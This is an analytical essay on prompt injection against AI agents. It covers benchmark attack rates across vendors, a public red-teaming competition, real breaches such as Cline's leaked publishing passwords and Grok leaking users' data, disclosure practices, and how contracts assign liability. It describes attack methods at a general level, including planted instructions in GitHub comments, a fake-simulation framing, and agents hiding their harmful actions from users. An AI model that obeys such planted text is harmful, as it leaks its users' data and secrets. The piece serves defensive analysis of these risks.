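The newest leading models resist prompt injection much better than those of a year ago, but some of their competitors remain easy to attack. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, starts from realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones the company's researchers have discovered. The goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are wide enough that models with similar scores may not differ. At the other end of the list, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

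Vendors report rapid improvement from one model to the next, but their figures are seldom comparable across companies. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

| Newer model | Test | What the rate measures | Previous model | Newer model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks through outside content | Share of attempts that succeed | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21% |
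| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2.0% |

The two rates for Astra differ so much partly because they measure different things. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who succeeds in 0.21% of attempts would succeed at least once in 15 tries about 3% of the time. Another reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and used GPT-Red again in its internal tests, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from outside the company.

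Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack broke through the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% of the time and a hundred attempts 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a hundred attempts would almost always succeed, so some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others.

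Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios, compared with a 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.8 with safeguards. The Decoder suggested that this might have solved the problem for browsers. This is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were independent, it would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar ones. Attackers will also look for scenarios that Anthropic did not think of.

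Later models have continued this progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model at that point on an external injection benchmark. Opus 5.5 has since tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest rate of any model on Gray Swan's test, according to Anthropic's launch page, as quoted by Digital Matters.

Some newer models have done worse than their predecessors. On OpenAI's test of attacks through connected services such as email, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from its predecessor's 0.998, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI has since retired the test because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to be informative. PromptArmor found a larger decline at Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi, where K3 failed in 31.4% of cases and the later K3.1 Pro failed in 50.0%.

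### The public competition of 2026

Most of these tests use automated attacks or attacks that people wrote earlier. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that invited the public to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

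The agents in the 41 scenarios used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one, the participant had to get the agent to mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened from the user.

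Every model failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Real attackers usually have a harder job than the participants, who saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. They also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, and Kimi K2, which they tested both ways, resisted somewhat better with reasoning on. However, participants could not adjust an attack during a longer conversation, as a real attacker might.

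Vendors can't simply wait for smarter models to solve prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on the model family and how its maker trains it than on raw ability. Across the models they compared, general ability, measured by a test of difficult science questions, was only weakly related to resistance, and chance could explain the relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

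Google's record shows that models are hard to defend against prompt injection but can improve. Google had already hardened Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still came last in the competition, though it was older than some of its competitors. When Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks from the competition on other models, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 then had the lowest attack success rates on PromptArmor's benchmark.

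Some weaknesses are common to the whole industry. In one family of nearly identical attacks, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked against every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. Dziemian and colleagues see these shared weaknesses as a reason to add defences outside the model.

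The competition also shows that finding weaknesses can be cheap. The prize money was less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the organisers' work and the computing. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and could train on them. A large vendor should be able to afford this kind of testing, though fixing the weaknesses it finds may cost far more.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

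There is much less evidence of real harm than of successful attacks in tests, and a test result is not the probability of a real breach. Most of the best-known attacks on commercial agents, including EchoLeak, were demonstrations by researchers.

Attackers are trying to exploit prompt injection. In April 2026, Google's security researchers reported on a search of a public archive of web pages for planted instructions. Many of the instructions were pranks or attempts to win better treatment from AI search tools. The malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they were mostly crude. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam site with hidden text that told AI systems to approve its advertisement.

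At least one attack caused a serious breach. Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort problem reports posted on its public code page. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could take over the agent and expose the passwords Cline used to publish its software. He warned the company at the start of January 2026, received no answer and published his findings in February. According to Khan, someone else had already used the method to steal the passwords. An altered version of Cline soon appeared, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the company withdrew it. It installed another AI agent without users' permission. That agent was not malicious, but the thief could have installed something much worse.

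Such cases show that injection can do damage, but not how much is lost each year. If losses are small, modest spending may be right. In the worked example, cutting the potential losses from $200 million to $50 million lowers the best level of spending from $13.1 million to $6.1 million. But a low count of known thefts is weak evidence that losses are low. The competition required participants to hide their attacks from the user, and they did so thousands of times. If an agent quietly sends a file to a stranger, the victim may never connect the consequences with the agent. Losses could also rise quickly as people give agents access to more accounts.

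### Do developers spend too little?

A firm would appear to be underinvesting if it left out a cheap defence it knew about, or released a product before adding protection it already knew how to build. A residual attack rate that nobody knows how to remove does not show underinvestment.

The leading vendors are spending something on defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists resistance to injection among the largest safety gains over the previous model, and OpenAI cut successful attacks in its own tests by a factor of 18 in one generation. This rules out the most extreme result of the worked example, in which a vendor that bears a tiny share of the losses spends nothing.

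Developers may still be spending too little. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to scaling up a method it had already used. If doing so removed most of the remaining failures, OpenAI had probably not reached diminishing returns with the earlier model. The company could answer that scaling the method took time and research, and that it put the improvement into its next major model. Without knowing when the better training became possible and what it cost, outsiders can't say whether the earlier model should have had it.

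The case is stronger against the vendors at the bottom of PromptArmor's list. Their competitors have shown that much lower attack success rates are possible, and Google and others have published descriptions of their methods. xAI lowered its rate from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7, so most of the earlier weakness was removable. Part of the gap has innocent explanations. A company with few customers who run agents has less theft to prevent, which lowers the amount worth spending on defence, and it may lack the staff to copy a competitor's training. Those reasons partly excuse a rate a few points above the leader's, but hardly one at which most attacks succeed.

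The clearest omissions are in blocking the routes by which data leaves. Researchers had been stealing data through images in chatbots' answers for about two years before EchoLeak. Microsoft's barrier against it still had a gap in one approved service, and a year later Varonis found a similar gap in Bing. Checking every approved service for such gaps takes some engineering but barely inconveniences users. Cline could have avoided its failure with even less effort, by reading a warning and acting on it. In both cases the firm that deployed the agent was at fault, so the evidence implicates deployers more than the companies that trained the models.

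CaMeL is harder to judge. A vendor may sensibly leave it out of a shopping assistant, because it would stop the assistant from doing some tasks and make customers pay for nearly three times as many tokens. Leaving it out is much harder to defend for an agent that reads both a hospital's records and mail from strangers, because the people a leak would hurt have no say in the decision.

It is not known whether the leading vendors underinvest in resisting prompt injection, because neither their spending on defences nor the losses that injections cause are public.

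## What buyers can find out about a product's resistance

As Shavell's work on accident law implies, a vendor cannot charge more for resistance to prompt injection if buyers cannot see it. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that the same ignorance can stop a market from working. The seller of a used car knows whether it is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers can't tell, so they offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and as they withdraw, the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less. In Akerlof's numerical example, nobody sells a car, even though buyers value every car at 50% more than its owner does.

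Sellers of AI agents don't have to withdraw from the market, because they can cut back on protection instead. Suppose two companies sell agents that look alike. A customer of the careful company can expect to lose $10 a year to injection, and a customer of the careless one $50. The extra protection costs the careful company $20 per customer. If customers could see the difference, they would pay up to $40 more for the safer agent, and protection would be profitable. If they can't, and each agent seems equally likely to be the safer one, they expect to lose $30 with either and will pay the same for both. The careful company then earns $20 less per customer than its competitor. If it drops the protection, it saves that $20, and each of its customers can expect to lose another $40 a year.

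AI vendors know less about their products' resistance to prompt injection than the used-car sellers in Akerlof's model know about their cars, because new attacks can surprise them. But vendors do have test results, which they need not publish. Customers also learn less from experience than car owners do. Most agents record their actions, so a user could in principle spot an attack, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

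Akerlof mentioned guarantees and brand names as remedies when buyers can't judge quality. A promise to pay for injection losses would help buyers judge a product's resistance because it would cost a vendor with weak defenses more than one with strong defenses. Without such a promise, buyers depend on what vendors publish and what outsiders discover.

### What four companies disclosed in spring 2026

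VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by the end of May 2026. It found no industry standard for testing prompt injection, and no two companies had measured the same thing.

| Company and product | Where the agent was working | Attacker | Unit | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Adaptive software and professional testers, plus a one-week public bounty | Attack success rate | Up to 10 per scenario in the browser, 100 in tool use, 200 in coding and computer use |
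| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connected services such as email | Attacks OpenAI already knew | Robustness score (higher is better) | One overall score |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No figures | No figures | A statement that resistance had increased | No figures |
| Meta, Llama with add-on safeguards | The 97 tasks of AgentDojo | Attacks from a public benchmark | Attack success rate | One overall rate |

Buyers can't directly compare the 3.7% failure rate that OpenAI's score implies with the 31.5% that Anthropic reported for its unprotected browser agent, because the tests were different. OpenAI used known attacks on connected services, while Anthropic gave skilled people ten tries at each of 129 browser environments. Meta's figures describe the benefit of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that developers can add to a model, rather than a finished product's resistance to attack.

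Changing the test can reverse how products rank. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, which TechRepublic reported in August, Luna did best and Sol worst, with less than a percentage point between them. On a Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5, Sol did best and Luna worst. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against Sol and a 43.9% chance against Luna.

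Test results also depend on a model's settings. When Anthropic switched on step-by-step reasoning, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better while coding but worse while using a browser. A result can also look better or worse depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In coding tests with reasoning on, Gray Swan's attacking software succeeded in only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5. But it had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of them. The second figure matters more to a company that a determined thief might target.

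Results are also hard to compare over time. In an earlier article about Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had stopped reporting results for attacks by users themselves. The change was reasonable because indirect injection is the bigger threat to businesses, but it made year-to-year comparisons harder. Anthropic has since retired another benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum.

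### Why a product's figure may not apply to the API

Many companies build their own agent instead of buying a finished one, using a model they rent through an API, an interface that lets their software use the model. The low browser rate that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 came from Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the API supplies the model without those safeguards.

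In Anthropic's July figures, no browser attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode checks incoming material for injections and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. Someone using auto mode could reasonably treat the two models as equally safe, but a company that built its own browser agent without those safeguards would face a much higher risk with Mythos 5, the more powerful model.

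Such a company can add its own safeguards and may give its agent less access than Anthropic's test did, so its true rate could be higher or lower than either of the vendor's figures. The rate with safeguards can also change for the same model. For Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, Anthropic reported a browser rate with safeguards of 0.5% in May and 0.08% in July. The rate without safeguards was the same in both documents, so a change in the safeguards probably explains the difference.

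VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to their installation, and to run their own tests before an agent goes live. This is good advice for a bank with a security team, but the testing is expensive for a small firm because rare failures take many attempts to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a buyer would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each product to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. The buyer would also need people who can devise new attacks, since a vendor may already have trained its model against the familiar ones.

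### How openness can make a vendor look worse

Of the four companies, Anthropic published the highest attack rate in spring 2026, but it also published the most results and used the hardest tests. It also reported that Opus 4.8 had done worse at coding than its predecessor. A buyer who compared only the headline figures would have ranked Anthropic last. Google had no figure for Gemini 3 that would count against it in such a comparison.

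Buyers could in theory push vendors to publish their test results by assuming that any vendor that doesn't publish has bad ones. The vendor with the best results would publish them, the next best would then have to publish too or be grouped with the rest, and so on. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made versions of this argument in 1981. But the argument requires results that buyers can trust and compare. When every vendor picks its own test, a vendor that publishes nothing may have bad results, no results, or good results that would look worse than a competitor's results on an easier test.

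Anthropic has kept publishing detailed figures anyway. By July its models also led the Gray Swan benchmark, so the figures were good advertising. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the lemons argument, because a vendor would be unlikely to advertise resistance if no customer would pay for it. A vendor whose results get worse has less reason to draw attention to them. When OpenAI's score for connected services fell, it published the lower score but, according to VentureBeat, did not present it as a decline.

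### Whether a shared benchmark has helped

The Gray Swan competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A shared competition avoids some of the problems with vendors' own tests. In the round Dziemian and colleagues describe, for example, the models appeared under random names, so participants could not concentrate on a famous one.

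Anthropic and OpenAI both now report results on Gray Swan's attacks, and both give the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. Their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol still differ, at 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, which may explain the difference. A buyer can compare models within either document but should not compare a figure from one with a figure from the other.

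Comparisons within a document also need care. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have favoured the competitors, yet Claude still did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, was at a disadvantage because it had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so Anthropic warned that the model's score was not directly comparable.

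Buyers cannot run the full benchmark themselves, because Dziemian and colleagues released the software but withheld most of the attacks. The researchers offer evaluations on the full set on request. They also plan new scenarios for each round, because attacks go out of date. The new scenarios keep the benchmark useful for comparing current models, but buyers can learn little from a vendor's score about whether it has improved since the previous round.

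Most of these results are for models, but many customers buy finished agents. Reflection says it is sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty with other leading developers, in which people will attack agents as companies sell them. If the organisers publish results for each product, those will be much closer to what buyers need. For now, the shared benchmark mainly helps buyers choose between leading models, and does little for someone choosing between two small companies' email assistants.

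### Reporting a flaw

Buyers can also learn about weaknesses from researchers who find them, but researchers first need a way to tell the company. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel, not even a security email address, at 96 companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI risks and only 8% had no channel.

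Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection was in scope, meaning that the company would accept a report about it, in ten of 14 mentions (71%). Even if each of the ten came from a different company, those companies would be less than 4% of the sample. The percentage covers only the few policies that address prompt injection, so it can't be used to judge how the whole industry treats it.

The study sorts companies into three groups. It classes 46 as proactive because they explain how to report AI flaws, although some of these send the reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. Another 115 are silent about AI. The remaining 103 are restrictive. Most of these have no reporting channel at all, and seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. A company that is silent about AI flaws may still fix them. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed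 a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

How a researcher describes a flaw can affect whether a company accepts it. When policies defined AI flaws by the security failure they caused, such as unauthorised access to data, those flaws were in scope 91% of the time. A researcher may therefore do better to report a bug as a data leak than as a prompt injection. Researchers may also not know whom to tell. A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to fix the model, and its customers may not know which model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's provider or tell researchers where to send them.

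### Three bounties and no public warning

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents that work on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. The agents run in GitHub Actions, which automates tasks on a project. Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University put instructions in titles and comments, and the agents revealed secret keys that give access to other systems. For Copilot, someone first had to assign the attacker's text to the agent as a task.

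All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid $100 for them, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic had rated the flaw critical, and the keys could easily be worth more than $100 to a thief. But Piao and colleagues found that, of 13 companies with separate price ranges for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most comparable conventional flaws and four paid less.

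Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid in November. GitHub at first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number. CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue, and companies use software to check their systems against it. Anthropic added to the security notes in its documentation, but customers would have had to reread them to find out.

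The missing CVE numbers mattered because customers can keep using old versions of these tools. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version. Microsoft, by contrast, gave the EchoLeak flaw a CVE number even though it had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

The companies' fixes were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one command and left the agent with more tools than a security review needs, while Google had added warnings to the model's instructions. He thought the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, though he had not tried a full bypass. In a public notice, a vendor normally tells users which version is safe. To be accurate in this case, the vendor might have had to admit that no version was completely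 safe, which is awkward for the vendor but valuable to a customer deciding what the agent may access.

### A leak that was still open after eleven weeks

On 3 June 2026, the security company Adversa AI told xAI that a web page could make its Grok chatbot leak a user's private information. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. Grok would then send the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation, without warning the user or asking for approval.

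xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and received no answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, and the company went public the next day in Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), leaving out the exact text of the attack. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication.

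When Adversa AI published, xAI had known for eleven weeks that strangers could read its users' conversations, and it had neither closed the leak nor warned those users. Anyone who compared chatbots in July could not have known about the leak. Researchers often give a vendor 90 days before they publish, so Adversa AI was slightly early by that standard. It also sells protection for AI agents and benefits from such stories.

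xAI had dismissed similar reports before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher whose reports the company had all closed as "Informational". One of them concerned a leak of chat messages and internet addresses. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, the researcher's own account, says that xAI saw no practical impact in that leak, which he had reproduced with three volunteers.

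### When vendors call it expected behaviour

Companies give several reasons for rejecting reports about AI. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, eight companies excluded reports without a demonstrated impact on security, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five objected that such results are hard to reproduce. OpenAI argued that a model's security problems are not separate flaws that the company can fix directly, and GitHub wrote that it accepted a low risk in exchange for usability. These reasons cover all kinds of AI problems, including false answers and users who trick a chatbot themselves. They are more convincing for problems like these than for theft by a stranger.

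These arguments have some force for prompt injection too. If training can't guarantee that a model ignores planted instructions, one more successful attack doesn't reveal a new defect in the model. But an agent's maker also controls which tools and secrets the agent can reach. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed two weeks of daily reports on flaws in coding agents and chatbots and observed that vendors had left many of the flaws unfixed after 90 or 120 days. In most of these cases, it seemed that a fix would have made the product much less useful. "Expected behaviour" then means that the vendor has chosen usefulness over security, and customers need to know that before they buy.

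Researchers said that a design flaw in the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to tools, exposed as many as 200,000 servers to takeover. They repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design, but Anthropic answered that the protocol was working as intended. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) reports ten serious CVE entries for products that used the protocol. Each product's maker had to deal with a problem that, according to the researchers, Anthropic could have reduced for all of them with one change.

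### Why vendors need not publicise every successful attack

A public notice for every successful injection would be of little use to buyers. The first Gray Swan competition alone would have led to thousands of notices, many about variations on the same idea, and customers would struggle to find the few that required them to act. Publishing the attacks in full could also help thieves. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all against the open-weight model Qwen, after checking that none worked on the closed models. They gave the full set to the British and American government institutes.

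mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* agrees that a single successful prompt is not a vulnerability, but argues for more openness. Blocking one prompt does little, because researchers soon find another, and calling the problem fixed gives customers false confidence. The essay recommends treating injections like malware, which security teams share openly so that everyone can defend against it. It would reserve formal vulnerability reports for mistakes in an agent's design.

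This distinction fits the cases above. Customers needed to know that an agent which read strangers' comments could also reach their secret keys, which versions were affected, and what they could switch off, but they did not need the exact words Guan put in a comment. Grok's users needed to know that asking for a summary of a web page could expose their conversation. Such warnings would be few enough to read and would give an attacker little help. But a company that issued them would look less secure than a competitor that kept quiet, unless the law required both to report.

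## Who pays under present contracts and law

After a data leak, contracts and the law determine who bears the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that an online shop builds a customer-support agent on a model it rents through an API for $60,000 a year. The agent can look up orders and send emails. A stranger sends in a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the agent emails the stranger the records of 20,000 customers. The leak costs the shop $2 million in investigators' fees, customer notices and lost sales, and it costs the customers $1 million in fraud and wasted time.

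The thief is liable for the whole loss, but victims rarely find the thief, let alone collect any money. In practice, the customers, the shop (or its insurer) and the model vendor bear it.

### What the shop can recover from the vendor

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses get its models "as is", with no warranty that the output is free of errors. Customers have to judge whether the output suits their purpose and where a person should review it. If the shop still had a valid claim, Anthropic would not pay for indirect losses, such as lost profits, goodwill or data. Its total liability would be capped at the shop's fees for the previous 12 months, which come to $60,000, or 2% of the $3 million loss. The cap also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability, and to damage that Anthropic could have foreseen.

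The shop might argue that Anthropic broke its promise to keep customers' data confidential, which requires it to protect inputs and outputs with at least reasonable care. But the model returned its output only to the shop's own software, which then sent the email, so Anthropic disclosed nothing to the stranger. Even if an arbitrator sided with the shop, the cap would still apply.

OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 also capped what a customer could recover at what it had paid in the previous 12 months. Customers could claim indirect losses if OpenAI failed to follow its own security measures, but only up to the cap. OpenAI also disclaimed responsibility for security failures caused by third-party content, and a successful prompt injection fits that description. A new agreement took effect in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, it keeps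 the same cap.

Microsoft's standard Customer Agreement also caps liability for subscriptions at what the customer paid over 12 months. The cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, unless the liability relates to customers' data.

These caps have exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 agreement removed the cap for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but California law governs its American contracts, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

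A dispute over a faulty software update shows how much money can depend on whether a vendor was grossly negligent. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, partly because Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. Few prompt injections would support such a claim, since even careful vendors fail to stop some of them. The claim would be easier to make against a vendor that knew of a leak and left it open for months, as xAI did with Grok.

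The largest customers often negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches than the published terms provide. A small business usually has to accept the standard contract.

Because the cap depends on fees, the vendor's exposure doesn't grow with the sensitivity of the data. A clinic might pay a few thousand dollars a year for an agent that can read every patient's file. But an attack that worked against thousands of customers at once could expose the vendor to claims worth up to a year of their combined fees. That would be a serious threat only if the customers could show that the vendor was liable.

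The newest features often come with even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for beta services at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement excluded all liability for beta services. Companies often release new kinds of agent as betas or previews, when they know least about how attackers will exploit them.

### Why vendors cover copyright claims and not leaks

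An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that third parties bring against the other party to a contract. If a publisher sues the shop because the model's output copied a book, Anthropic will defend the shop and pay the judgment, with some exceptions. Anthropic has not promised to do the same if the shop's customers sue because the agent leaked their records. OpenAI's indemnity for output also covers only intellectual property claims, according to its *Service terms* (2026). Google Cloud describes its two AI indemnities, one for training data and one for generated output, as protection against intellectual property claims.

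Vendors did not always offer this protection. Anthropic announced its version at the end of 2023, after Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and others had introduced theirs (JD Supra, *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*). Vendors can evidently accept liability for a risk that worries their customers, at least once their competitors have done so.

As with copyright, the vendor chooses the training that creates or reduces the risk of prompt injection, and the customer cannot inspect it. But a vendor that covered leaks would also be paying for its customers' mistakes. A shop that gives its agent the whole database and an unrestricted email account takes a bigger risk than one that lets its agent read a single order at a time, and it would have less reason to be careful if the vendor paid for everything. Vendors deal with a similar problem in copyright by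 attaching conditions. OpenAI, for example, withdraws its indemnity if the customer switched off relevant safety features. A vendor could similarly limit cover for injection losses to customers that restricted what their agents could reach.

At present, indemnities for leaks mostly require the business using the model to protect the developer. If one of the shop's customers sues Anthropic over data that the shop provided, the shop has agreed to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract, a list that does not include negligence. The shop can recover at most $60,000 from Anthropic but could owe it far more, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

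Courts often read such a clause narrowly when it would make one company pay for another's negligence, so the shop might not have to pay. Still, the clause gives Anthropic a strong position in any negotiation. OpenAI's 2025 agreement similarly required customers to cover claims related to the applications they built. Google Cloud's customers must cover claims arising from their data and applications, and in October 2026 Google extended the clause to breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

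### What a consumer can recover

Someone who uses a vendor's own agent at home cannot hold a shop responsible. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) disclaims any promise that users' content will be secure and limits the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the user's payments over 12 months. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) uses a six-month period, so the limit at the same price is $120. Google's limit is also based on 12 months' payments, with a minimum of a few hundred dollars.

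| Company | Most a business can recover | Most a consumer can recover | Outsiders' claims the vendor covers for business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Intellectual property |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Intellectual property |
| Microsoft | 12 months' payments | One month's fee, or $10 for a free service | Intellectual property |

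These are standard American terms, and local law can override them. European consumer law, for instance, can void an unfair limit on liability. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in the United States Senate, would stop AI developers from using some terms of this kind.

The companies also make users responsible for what agents do. OpenAI's terms, updated in November 2026, hold users responsible for the actions its agents take and the content they share "on your behalf". Lawyers could dispute whether an agent that obeys a thief's email is still acting on the user's behalf. Anthropic's consumer terms are clearer because they make the user responsible for "all Actions". They also require users to indemnify Anthropic for claims related to those actions, whereas OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations.

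Anthropic's consumer terms tell users not to rely on an agent's actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. Its advice for Cowork, an agent that works with files and runs code, is more realistic. *Using Cowork safely* says users shouldn't expect to check every command, but should watch for unexpected behaviour and keep the agent to websites they trust. A user who follows this sensible advice can still miss the moment when a planted instruction takes effect.

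Most American users also give up the right to sue in court. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. They also prohibit class actions, and few people would go through arbitration alone for $240.

### The case for shared responsibility

AI companies defend this division of risk by describing security as a shared responsibility. The phrase comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures its data centres and the customer secures whatever it runs in them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, applied the idea to agents in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026). The paper gives roles to developers, deployers, toolmakers, the websites that agents visit, and users, according to the defences each controls.

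The best argument for this view is that the same injection can do very different amounts of damage. The Forum points out that an attack with little effect on a tightly confined agent could steal data from one with broad access to files and passwords. The vendor often doesn't know which kind of agent its customer has built, and it may not know about weaknesses in outside tools the customer has added. If the vendor had to pay for every leak, careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices, and the vendor might refuse to serve hospitals or banks at all.

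The Forum sets out what each party can do to prevent prompt injection, but not who should pay when one of them fails. The contracts settle that, mostly in the vendor's favour. The 12-month cap would still limit what the shop could recover if OpenAI or Anthropic did its part badly. If the failure were the shop's, it would bear its own losses and perhaps the vendor's legal costs.

Responsibility is also divided less clearly than in cloud computing. A cloud customer that leaves a database open to the public has failed at a task recognised as its own. When an agent obeys a planted email, the model has failed to ignore the instruction and the deployer has failed to contain the result, so the developer and the deployer can plausibly blame each other. Some of the duties placed on users are hard to perform. The Forum itself warns that approval requests which people click through may create only the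 "illusion of oversight".

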